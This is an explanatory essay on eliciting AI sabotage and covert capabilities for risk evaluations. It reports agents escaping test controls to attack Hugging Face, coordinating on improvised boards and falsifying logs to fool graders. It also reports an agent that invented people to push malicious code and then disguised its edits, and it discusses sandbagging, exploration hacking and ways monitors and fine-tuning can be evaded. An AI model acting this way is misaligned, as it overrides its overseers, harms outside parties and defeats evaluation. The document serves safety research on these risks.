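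The prompt supplied a procedure that the models hadn't come up with, but they differed in how well they could follow it. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 came close to the 1% target, while Mythos 5.1 fell short with the same procedure.

Anthropic tried only a few ways of asking Mythos 5.1 to devise such a procedure, so the results don't show that it can't. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had little confidence in Opus 4.6's results on a related test because it considered the model so "under-elicited." He recommends assuming that future models have the ability, partly because a model trying to evade its overseers would have a reason to fail the test.

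### Borrowed skill or an early look at a stronger model?

People who doubt elicited scores can argue that the help itself supplies some of the skill. Anthropic found on LinuxArena that optimizing the prompt markedly raised the scores of nearly all the models it tested, without changing their weights. A prompt search, like training against a monitor, may also exploit that monitor's particular weaknesses. A deployed model wouldn't have had the search's trial runs to draw on.

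SHADE-Arena shows how much the procedure matters. In the spring, Mythos Preview scored about 4–5% with visible reasoning. In the September system card, it matched the 16–17% of Mythos 5.1. Nobody had made Mythos Preview more capable in the meantime, but Anthropic had started optimizing the prompts and had changed the monitor. The companion notes *SHADE-Arena* describe the earlier monitor as based on Opus 4.6. A newer monitor would normally make sabotage harder, so the prompts are the more likely cause. Some of the increase may also be luck, since Anthropic reports the highest-scoring prompt for each model and condition.

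The same LinuxArena results give some support to the opposing view, that red teams supply what a slightly stronger model would provide for itself. Anthropic ran every model with every prompt. Sonnet 5 stayed near zero with all of them, while Mythos 5.1 gained the most. So Mythos 5.1 must have contributed something important itself, although this doesn't show that it could have succeeded without the prompts.

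Hidden reasoning also seems to give older models some of the advantage that later models have without it. It protected Opus 4 from a mistake the model made in every case Anthropic examined, and later models make that mistake less often even when their reasoning is visible. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos 5.1 got about two thirds of its hidden-reasoning score when the monitor could read everything. But it needed optimized prompts to do so, so the result doesn't show how well it would do without them.

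Both views can be right about the same result. In the earlier example, the red team's plan raised success from 12% to 60%. Reporting 60% as the model's own rate would be wrong, because the model devised a workable plan only 20% of the time. But if a later model devised one 80% of the time and was no better at carrying it out, its unaided success rate would be 80% × 60% = 48%. Evaluators would have had some warning of that jump from the aided score, but very little from the unaided one.

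Developers could test whether a model's score with help predicts how later models do without it. They would keep the tasks and the monitor fixed, record today's model's score with a plan or a hidden scratchpad, and then check whether the next model reaches the same score unaided. They would need to test each kind of help separately, because a model might learn to plan for itself long before it learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning. Anthropic's system cards don't yet allow this comparison, because the monitor and the prompts have changed along with the models.

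## What do models devise when no red team helps them?

A plan supplied by a red team saves a model the work of planning and gives every copy of the model the same plan. Without one, a stateless model, which keeps no memory between calls, has to work out its plan again in each call. If the plan requires coordination across several calls, the model has to arrive at the same plan independently in each one.

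Suppose five separate calls to a model each have to put a file in a blue, red or green folder. Any color will do as long as all five choose the same one, but no call can see what the others did. If each call chooses blue with probability 0.6, and red and green with probability 0.2 each, the chance that all five agree is

0.6<sup>5</sup> + 0.2<sup>5</sup> + 0.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.08

So the calls fail about 92% of the time, although every one of them leans toward blue. With more calls, even a strong preference may not be enough:

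| Chance that each call picks blue | 5 calls agree | 10 calls agree | 20 calls agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Now suppose the first call can leave a note naming its folder. If each of the other four matches the note 98% of the time, all five agree about 92% of the time (0.98<sup>4</sup>). No call has become better at choosing a folder or guessing the others' choices. An evaluator who saw only the rise from 8% to 92% might mistake it for a large gain in planning skill.

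The calls could also agree without a note if each reasoned that the alphabetically first color was the obvious choice. That would be a real skill, and copies of one model may be good at it because they tend to find the same things obvious.

A 2024 evaluation tested whether stateless models could devise and follow strategies against their overseers unaided, but the models it tested are now several generations old. Later system cards report on one part of that ability, which is taking an action in a small, fixed share of runs without any information about the other runs. In this test, Claude Mythos 5.1 never took the action unless the prompt supplied a procedure.

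### The Hugging Face incident

Outside such tests, models can sometimes leave notes even when a developer has tried to stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents (models in scaffolds that let them work through many steps on their own) on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Some of them got around the controls on their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

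Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 joined the attack, though nobody had asked for it. The instructions limited each agent to one particular flaw in one program, and agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was out of scope.

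The main board began with a request for help from an agent whose task was impossible. It served the same purpose as the note about the folder, since an agent's messages stayed on the board when the test system reset its environment and the agent lost its recent memory. The agent that started the board also passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent later directed work by hundreds of other agents.

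Some agents came up with the same idea separately. The agent that started the main board didn't know that another board had already been running for about five hours. Two agents also introduced personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and Wijk and colleagues think they did so independently. Agents often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because the sender and reader were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work.

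This is some evidence that copies of a model can converge without a shared plan. But the agents had days to do it and could read one another's messages once they found the board, whereas in the folder problem the calls have to agree on the first attempt.

### One agent's idea, used by hundreds

A single agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face and later found the first way to extract data. After the second discovery, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, so the 700 agents that joined didn't each invent the attack.

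Sharing makes rare ideas much more useful. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of coming up with a crucial idea. The chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents has it is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,200</sup> ≈ 70%

Pass@1,200 is the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents thinks of the idea. Only that agent benefits unless the agents share a message board, which lets the other 1,199 use the idea too but doesn't make any of them more likely to think of it.

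For many agents, other agents supplied the plan, as a red team does in a sabotage evaluation. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. But most agents didn't join the attack simply because another agent told them to. Among 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in learning about the program that would grade their tasks, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor. A language model made these classifications, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them in detail.

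They think the agents achieved some things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Some experiments depended on agents being willing to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall. Agents repeatedly misjudged when the system would reset them, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead with it.

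Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without doing the tasks. They didn't rely on those answers because they wrongly expected the grader to read the record of each run and reject anything obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past such a check. OpenAI hadn't set one up, so the answers would have passed.

The incident is weaker evidence about whether agents can evade attentive overseers. Many agents wanted to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, though every one the investigators found was a small test. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated grader rather than people, and often said so openly in their reasoning.

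The length of the incident also doesn't show how well the agents could hide. OpenAI reports that its staff had noticed agents using an improvised message board in late June and decided that the test didn't have to stop. In preliminary experiments after the incident, a second model that OpenAI uses to review risky actions in its coding product flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it reviewed. With that reviewer in place, the same behavior would have looked much less like successful subversion.

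The investigators warn that GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries may have made the agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. They relied heavily on Sol to analyze the transcripts because many ran to millions of tokens. Sol was one of the two models in the incident, although about 95% of the agents used the other.

### What training and the tests contributed

No red team wrote the agents' plan, but the agents had a lot of other help. They had tools and, in many cases, enough budget to run for days. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, to measure what the models could do at their best.

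Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The training used an official tool for exchanging messages, but agents sometimes improvised their own channels when they didn't have the tool. In May, for example, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents soon began finding notes like this and writing their own.

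OpenAI found that training had then reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made a message board a more obvious idea in July. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, unauthorized communication stayed about as common overall, but the rate of more serious cases rose sharply. The rewards may have built a new skill or made an occasional habit more common, which is the same question as in the dispute over reinforcement learning. Either way, the agents didn't invent the idea from nothing in the July tests.

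Impossible tasks mattered too. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Allowing for the size of each group, an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Being stuck on the task may not be the whole reason. An agent with a solvable task could finish before exploring much of its environment. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board, and some had budgets far beyond what its products allow. A test with short runs and solvable tasks might have found almost none of this behavior in the same model.

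"Unaided" is a matter of degree. These agents devised their own strategy, so the objection that a red team's engineers did the planning doesn't apply to them. But they had long runs and a good deal of relevant training, and an agent without these might have come up with much less.

### Unsanctioned actions at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem later that month. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which agents worked on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorized actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organizations.

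| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did this in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%, but these percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do it elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. The runs also weren't fully independent. Here too, agents could build on one another's work, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

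In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who decides what goes into the project. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

No one had told the agent to deceive anybody, and its targets were people who could question it. This makes the case better evidence of unprompted deception than the Hugging Face incident, where the agents were mainly trying to fool a program. It shows that the model could devise a deception and carry out several steps of it. The deception failed, so the case doesn't show that the model could fool a careful reviewer.

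AISI also helped these agents by giving them open internet access, turning off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and not telling them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so impossible tasks can't fully explain them. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in an exercise.

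### Looking for sabotage that nobody requested

In both incidents, agents broke the rules to complete their assigned task. A model might also sabotage a task because it objects to the result. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for such sabotage in four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

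Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and worked on changing, improving or monitoring an AI model. The assistant's tasks included writing training data and summarizing experimental results, and it could sabotage them by deliberately doing them badly. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the assistant was working on itself or another model, and whether it worked alone or with a user.

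Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulation. It played the user, made up the results of the assistant's tool calls, and could rewind the conversation to try a different approach if the assistant refused or suspected a test.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every run in the sample to be a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research meant to make a model less autonomous or less inclined to preserve itself. They refused openly rather than pretending to help. But when a model refuses a task, researchers can't see whether it would have sabotaged the work.

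Nobody asked the assistants for sabotage, but in three of the five main sets of scenarios, the simulating model had instructions to get the assistant to secretly sabotage the task by convincing it that the task was against its interests. This gave the assistant a motive but no plan. The absence of sabotage under that pressure is better evidence of a low propensity to sabotage than its absence during ordinary work would be.

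There are several reasons not to put too much weight on it:

- Without any confirmed sabotage, Souly and colleagues had difficulty tuning the grader, so its false alarms are easier to assess than the sabotage it might miss. Researchers could estimate the misses by telling a model to sabotage some of the same tasks and counting how many attempts the grader catches.
- They couldn't see GPT-5's full reasoning.
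- The early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. These models sometimes raised the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real, but a model that suspected a test could also behave better because of it.
- When asked to tell the simulation from the institute's real use of a coding assistant, no model did better than 62% on ordinary tasks, where guessing would give 50%. They recognized the sabotage scenarios much more reliably, apparently because the subject matter was so sensitive.

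Even a perfect version of this study would say little about capability. The rate of successful sabotage that researchers observe is

P(attempts sabotage) × P(succeeds | attempts sabotage)

If a model never attempts sabotage unprompted, its rate of spontaneous sabotage is zero whether its attempts would succeed 5% or 95% of the time. Tests such as SHADE-Arena tell the model to do the harmful task. This is designed to push the probability of an attempt close to 1, so that the test measures how likely an attempt is to succeed. A model that shows no spontaneous sabotage could therefore still score high on such a test.

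Propensity can also change greatly without any change to a model's weights. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, switching from the lighter instructions OpenAI uses in research to the scaffold and standing instructions of its coding product cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. The new scaffold may have made some of these actions harder as well as less likely, but the model still had the skill to do them. An evaluator who tested it only in the product's setup could have seen almost no attempts and wrongly concluded that it lacked that skill.

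## When does an elicited score bound the risk from a deployed model?

Suppose a red team trains a model until its success rate on a harmful task rises from 10% to 60%. The training may have taught the model a new skill or brought out one it already had. The difference hardly matters to a developer worried about someone stealing the weights, because the thief could run the same training. It matters much more to a developer worried about what the model might do by itself. Nobody will train the deployed model on the harmful task, so it won't have any skill that came only from that training.

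Redwood Research calls these two uses of elicitation human-bounding and generalization-bounding. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a person could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or training it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model itself might do in deployment, where an input could trigger behavior that never appeared in testing. Red teams use much the same techniques for both, so it's easy to take a score meant for one and apply it to the other.

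### When the threat is a person

Human-bounding elicitation depends on how the red team's labor and skill compare with the adversary's. Redwood Research's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are each probably more skilled, so if they can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. Everything the contractors add to the model, including new skills, counts toward the risk, provided the terrorists could add as much.

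A red team can also be more capable than the adversary it represents. UK AISI distinguishes adversaries by how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing power they have. Knowing the subject helps an adversary judge the model's answers as well as write prompts.

These bounds can also go out of date, because someone may later publish a better way to train or scaffold the model than the red team used. Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as methods improve. That works while the model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can respond to a worrying result. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the model even if a later test gives a worrying result.

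### When the threat is the model

For a model acting alone, a skill counts toward the risk if the model already has it or could pick it up in deployment. For example, the model might read a plan in a document or get one from another agent, as many agents did in the Hugging Face incident. So an evaluator can't dismiss a score just because the red team wrote the plan.

The table shows when each kind of help should count toward the risk.

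| Help | Someone using the developer's product | Someone with the weights | The model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room to reason | If the product lets the model reason at length | Yes, and no developer's monitor will read it | If the deployed model can reason before acting; hiding the reasoning counts only if the real monitor can't read it |
| Tools and memory | If the user can connect similar ones | If the person could build or download them | If they come with the deployment, or the model could set them up |
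| Supplied plan | If the user could write, find or buy one as good | If the person could write, find or buy one as good | If the model could devise it or come across it |
| Prompt search | Up to the number of prompts the user could try before the developer steps in | Up to the computing the person can afford | If ordinary inputs could have the same effect |
| Training on the task | If the developer lets users fine-tune the model | If the person has the data, money and expertise | If it removed an obstacle to using an existing skill, but not if it taught a new one |

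For the two human threats, the evaluator must find out what the adversary could obtain, which has little to do with what was in the model beforehand. Whether a skill is new or latent matters most in the last column, especially for training. If the 50-point gain in the opening example came from teaching the model a new skill, the model alone is still at 10%. If the training only stopped it from giving up early, 60% is a much better estimate, because some other input might have the same effect.

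### Could the model still beat its score?

A bound on the model's own behavior fails if the model does better in deployment than it did after elicitation. Redwood Research sets out what a developer would have to show to rule this out, which depends on whether the developer prompts the model or fine-tunes it.

A developer who relies on prompting would use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. The developer would first list what might make the model underperform. Redwood Research names three possible reasons: the model may be sandbagging, it may still have some aversion to harmful tasks, or it may be imitating people. A model that imitates people, when asked to fool a detector, writes what a person would write instead of working out what would fool the detector.

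Next, the developer argues that helpful-only training removes most of these causes. This training can only remove a cause that affects the model's behavior during the training itself. An aversion to harm probably does, so including some harmful tasks should remove it. But a model could save sandbagging for the few tests that matter most, in which case the training wouldn't remove it.

The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging on those tests. This could be evidence that the model can't come up with a sandbagging strategy, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it solves easy problems and fails hard ones, as one would expect. Redwood Research points out that a model that sandbags on only a few tasks will have odd-looking scores on them, while one that sandbags on many has to withstand the efforts of many engineers to make it better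 at them.

Evaluators can spot an odd score only if they know roughly what to expect. Redwood Research gives the example of a model manipulating its own internal activity to fool a probe, a detector that reads that activity. Nobody knows how good a model should be at this, so a low score wouldn't arouse suspicion.

Redwood Research didn't think the models of the time were capable of targeted sandbagging, but developers can no longer assume this. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's August 2026 warning that models could underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because someone told them to or by their own choice. One reason Anthropic gave was that a model may be reluctant to behave dishonestly. Such a model could score low on a deception test because it is honest, so its score would be weak evidence of how well it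 could deceive someone.

### What fine-tuning can miss

If the developer can't rule out sandbagging, the alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. The developer then has to show that the training removes the underperformance.

Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who picks five at random for training and keeps the other five for testing. One of the ten involves collusion, in which models secretly cooperate. If the model holds back only on that task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set and training misses it. The chance that training misses every task on which the model holds back is 22% if there are two such tasks and 8% if there are three.

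Collecting more tasks helps only if they include some of the kind the model holds back on. If ten of 100 tasks involve collusion, a random even split would leave all ten out of training less than once in 1,000 times.

But the more closely the training tasks resemble the test, the more likely the model is to learn the test from them. Making them less similar gives the model more room to sandbag on the test alone. A developer who only needs an upper bound can accept some teaching. The choice is harder for a developer who wants to know what the model could already do, because training tasks similar enough to make sandbagging difficult may also have taught the model the skills being tested.

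Training also has to reward the model for doing its best, and human demonstrations may not do that. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as people did. A model trained to work like a person might give up a method that suits it better. Suppose the demonstrations succeed 40% of the time, but the model would succeed 70% of the time using its own method. Training on the demonstrations could leave it at about 40%, and the developer would then report a bound that the model could easily exceed.

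People can partly make up for this by working longer, such as by spending a week preparing an example of something an agent does in five minutes. Extra time doesn't help if the model's best strategy is one that nobody would think of. Redwood Research gives the example of steganography, hiding a message in something that looks innocent. There are many ways to do it, and people may not guess which ones a particular model is good at.

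Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own strategies, but the exploration-hacking experiments showed that a model can avoid trying the ones that work. Redwood Research suggests telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it carries it out competently. That should deal with the worst cases, but someone still has to think of the strategy.

Another weakness of training on human demonstrations is that a model may be able to distinguish them from its own writing. It could then predict each word of a human's answer accurately and still underperform whenever it writes an answer itself. One proposed remedy is to splice human passages into the model's own answers at irregular points, so that the model can't predict whose words come next.

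Even when training rewards the right behavior, it may not remove the underperformance. A few examples may be enough to teach a rule as simple as "don't sandbag", and the experiments with password-locked models mostly support this. But if a model holds back on only one task in 1,000, its average loss barely changes, so training does little to correct the habit. Redwood Research also worries about abilities that don't come directly from training. A future model might be able to learn on the job for a month, even though its training covered only a few days. A developer who couldn't train it over a whole month might have no way to elicit that ability.

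A developer can tolerate some underperformance by leaving a safety margin. Suppose elicitation recovers all but about ten percentage points of the hidden skill in locked models. An elicited score of 25% would then suggest a true score of up to about 35%, well below a danger level of 50%. But the ten-point estimate comes from locked models, which may be easier to elicit than the model under test. Researchers can also check recovery only for skills they already know how to reveal.

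### Is it safer to give too much help?

All of these problems make a score too low, whereas teaching the model something makes it too high, which doesn't invalidate an upper bound. If a model fails at a dangerous task even with an expert's plan, a hidden scratchpad and training on similar tasks, the developer doesn't need to work out which skills were new.

Suppose a developer considers a success rate above 30% unacceptable and tests the model twice. In one test the model gets only the help it will have in deployment, and in the other it gets all the help the red team can think of.

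| Deployment help only | All the red team's help | Conclusion about the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Acceptable, if the elicitation was thorough |
| 5% | 60% | Depends on whether the model could supply or come across the extra help |
| 40% | 60% | Unacceptable without better safeguards |

The middle row is the only case where the developer has to decide whether the help created the skill or revealed it. As models improve, fewer will fail even with every kind of help, so developers will probably face this decision more often.

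Testing a model with generous help may also give early warning of what later models will do without it. UK AISI thinks elicitation experiments could be a cheap way to forecast this.

Overestimation does have costs. It can hide which safeguard works. Suppose a developer is choosing between two monitors:

| Test | Sabotage missed by monitor A | Sabotage missed by monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with deployment help | 8% | 24% |
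| Model with all the red team's help | 92% | 94% |

Against the model that will be deployed, monitor A misses only a third as much as monitor B. In the second row, however, both monitors look almost useless and about equally bad. A developer who saw only that row might buy the cheaper one, or give up on monitoring and rely on something worse.

Comparing models also becomes difficult. If one model scores 40% after a month of work on its prompts and another scores 25% after a day, the gap may reflect the difference in effort rather than the models. Giving both models the same help doesn't fully solve this because, as UK AISI warns, current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a prompt that helps one model may lower another's score. A fairer comparison would report each model's score with a common, simple setup alongside its best score, and say how much work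 went into the best one.

Testing with less help is easiest to justify when the extra help is unrealistic. Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought the model might still reliably do hour-long software tasks in a very expensive scaffold, such as one that runs it 1,000 times and takes a consensus. But METR didn't think such success would be strong evidence of sabotage risk, because the scaffold is costly and impractical and hour-long software tasks are probably far easier than dangerous sabotage.

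If each run cost $5, 1,000 runs would cost $5,000 per task. A government might pay that for an important target, but a deployed model would struggle to get that much compute unnoticed. An evaluator can reasonably leave out help that the threat in question couldn't get. But leaving out fine-tuning because it takes too long can make the score too low for every threat in the table.

### What the UK institute's protocol asks for

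UK AISI developed its protocol because elicitation practice was inconsistent and researchers found it hard to apply lessons from one experiment to the next. Its checklist includes establishing a baseline, planning the analysis, and running a small pilot study. It also includes looking for serious faults in the setup, making sure the model is using its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help.

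The checklist covers two problems from the argument about fine-tuning. Researchers have to account for differences between the training and test tasks and keep test material out of the training data. They also record the methods that failed, because otherwise a reader who sees a low score can't tell whether the institute tried one prompt or 100.

The protocol sorts adversaries by skill and resources, which works well for bounding the risk from people using the model but is less useful for bounding the risk from a model acting alone. For the second purpose, an evaluator would also have to record which parts of the red team's help the model could have come up with or found by itself.

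### What METR accepted and questioned

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how this works when a developer must defend a conclusion about a particular model. Anthropic (2025) argued in its pilot report that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks and couldn't reliably cover its tracks during them, even when prompted to.

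Anthropic put different amounts of effort into elicitation on its three tests of sabotage skills. On SHADE-Arena, it tried prompting and a little fine-tuning, but couldn't get the model to perform competently. For a test of deliberately doing poor research without getting caught, it refined the prompts by hand. For a test of devising strategies against occasional oversight, it used only the standard prompts. Anthropic said it wasn't highly confident in its elicitation on any of the three, and that better prompts could plausibly raise the scores noticeably.

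METR agreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks and mostly accepted that the model couldn't hide what it was doing during them. But it thought Anthropic was too quick to extend this to simple tasks. A model might recognize a test, or keep quiet about a goal, without having to reason about it in writing.

METR also questioned Anthropic's claim that training the model hard for reliability would make sandbagging difficult. If that training concentrated on short tasks, it might not have affected sandbagging on long ones. Redwood Research's point about whether training affects the underperformance therefore applies to a real model.

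METR wanted to know whether it was seeing the model at its best, so it gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that METR had enough access to get performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. Another was that no capability depended on special tools or elicitation methods METR didn't know about. Anthropic completed the list, but METR couldn't publish the answers. It could check them with only one employee, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

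In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had stronger objections than before. One of the two main ones was that Anthropic had given very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do autonomously.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed it.

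METR returned to the survey in May in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so even a unanimous answer could have fit a 1% chance or a 49% chance. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR also doubted that employees could judge the upper limits of elicitation for a model they hadn't used much. It judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't establish that the risk was very low, but accepted that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests.

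The March review also covered Opus 4.6's score on SHADE-Arena with a hidden scratchpad, which Anthropic had called an approximate upper bound. METR expected that further training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. Even so, the published score may have been too low as a limit on what the model could do.

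METR wanted tests that used reinforcement learning or fine-tuning to elicit hidden reasoning. Its preliminary results suggested that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring competently with its written reasoning turned off. A developer who expects sabotage to show up in written reasoning would want to know how often a model can do this after serious elicitation.

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. This is useful evidence about threats from people, because a public release lets a very large number of them try prompts and scaffolds. It is weaker evidence about threats from the model itself, because most users give the model no reason to sabotage anything. It also arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model.

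### The August 2026 report and later reviews

The argument about capability was still central to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. ITmedia, a Japanese technology site, reported that Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low".

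Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the elicitation themselves. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

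METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviewers can accept a conclusion about risk while doubting the estimate of capability behind it, because risk also depends on safeguards and on what the model tends to do.

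Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reviewers with that access could examine how hard a developer tried to elicit a skill, including failed attempts, without relying on a summary. Outside readers may gain less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.
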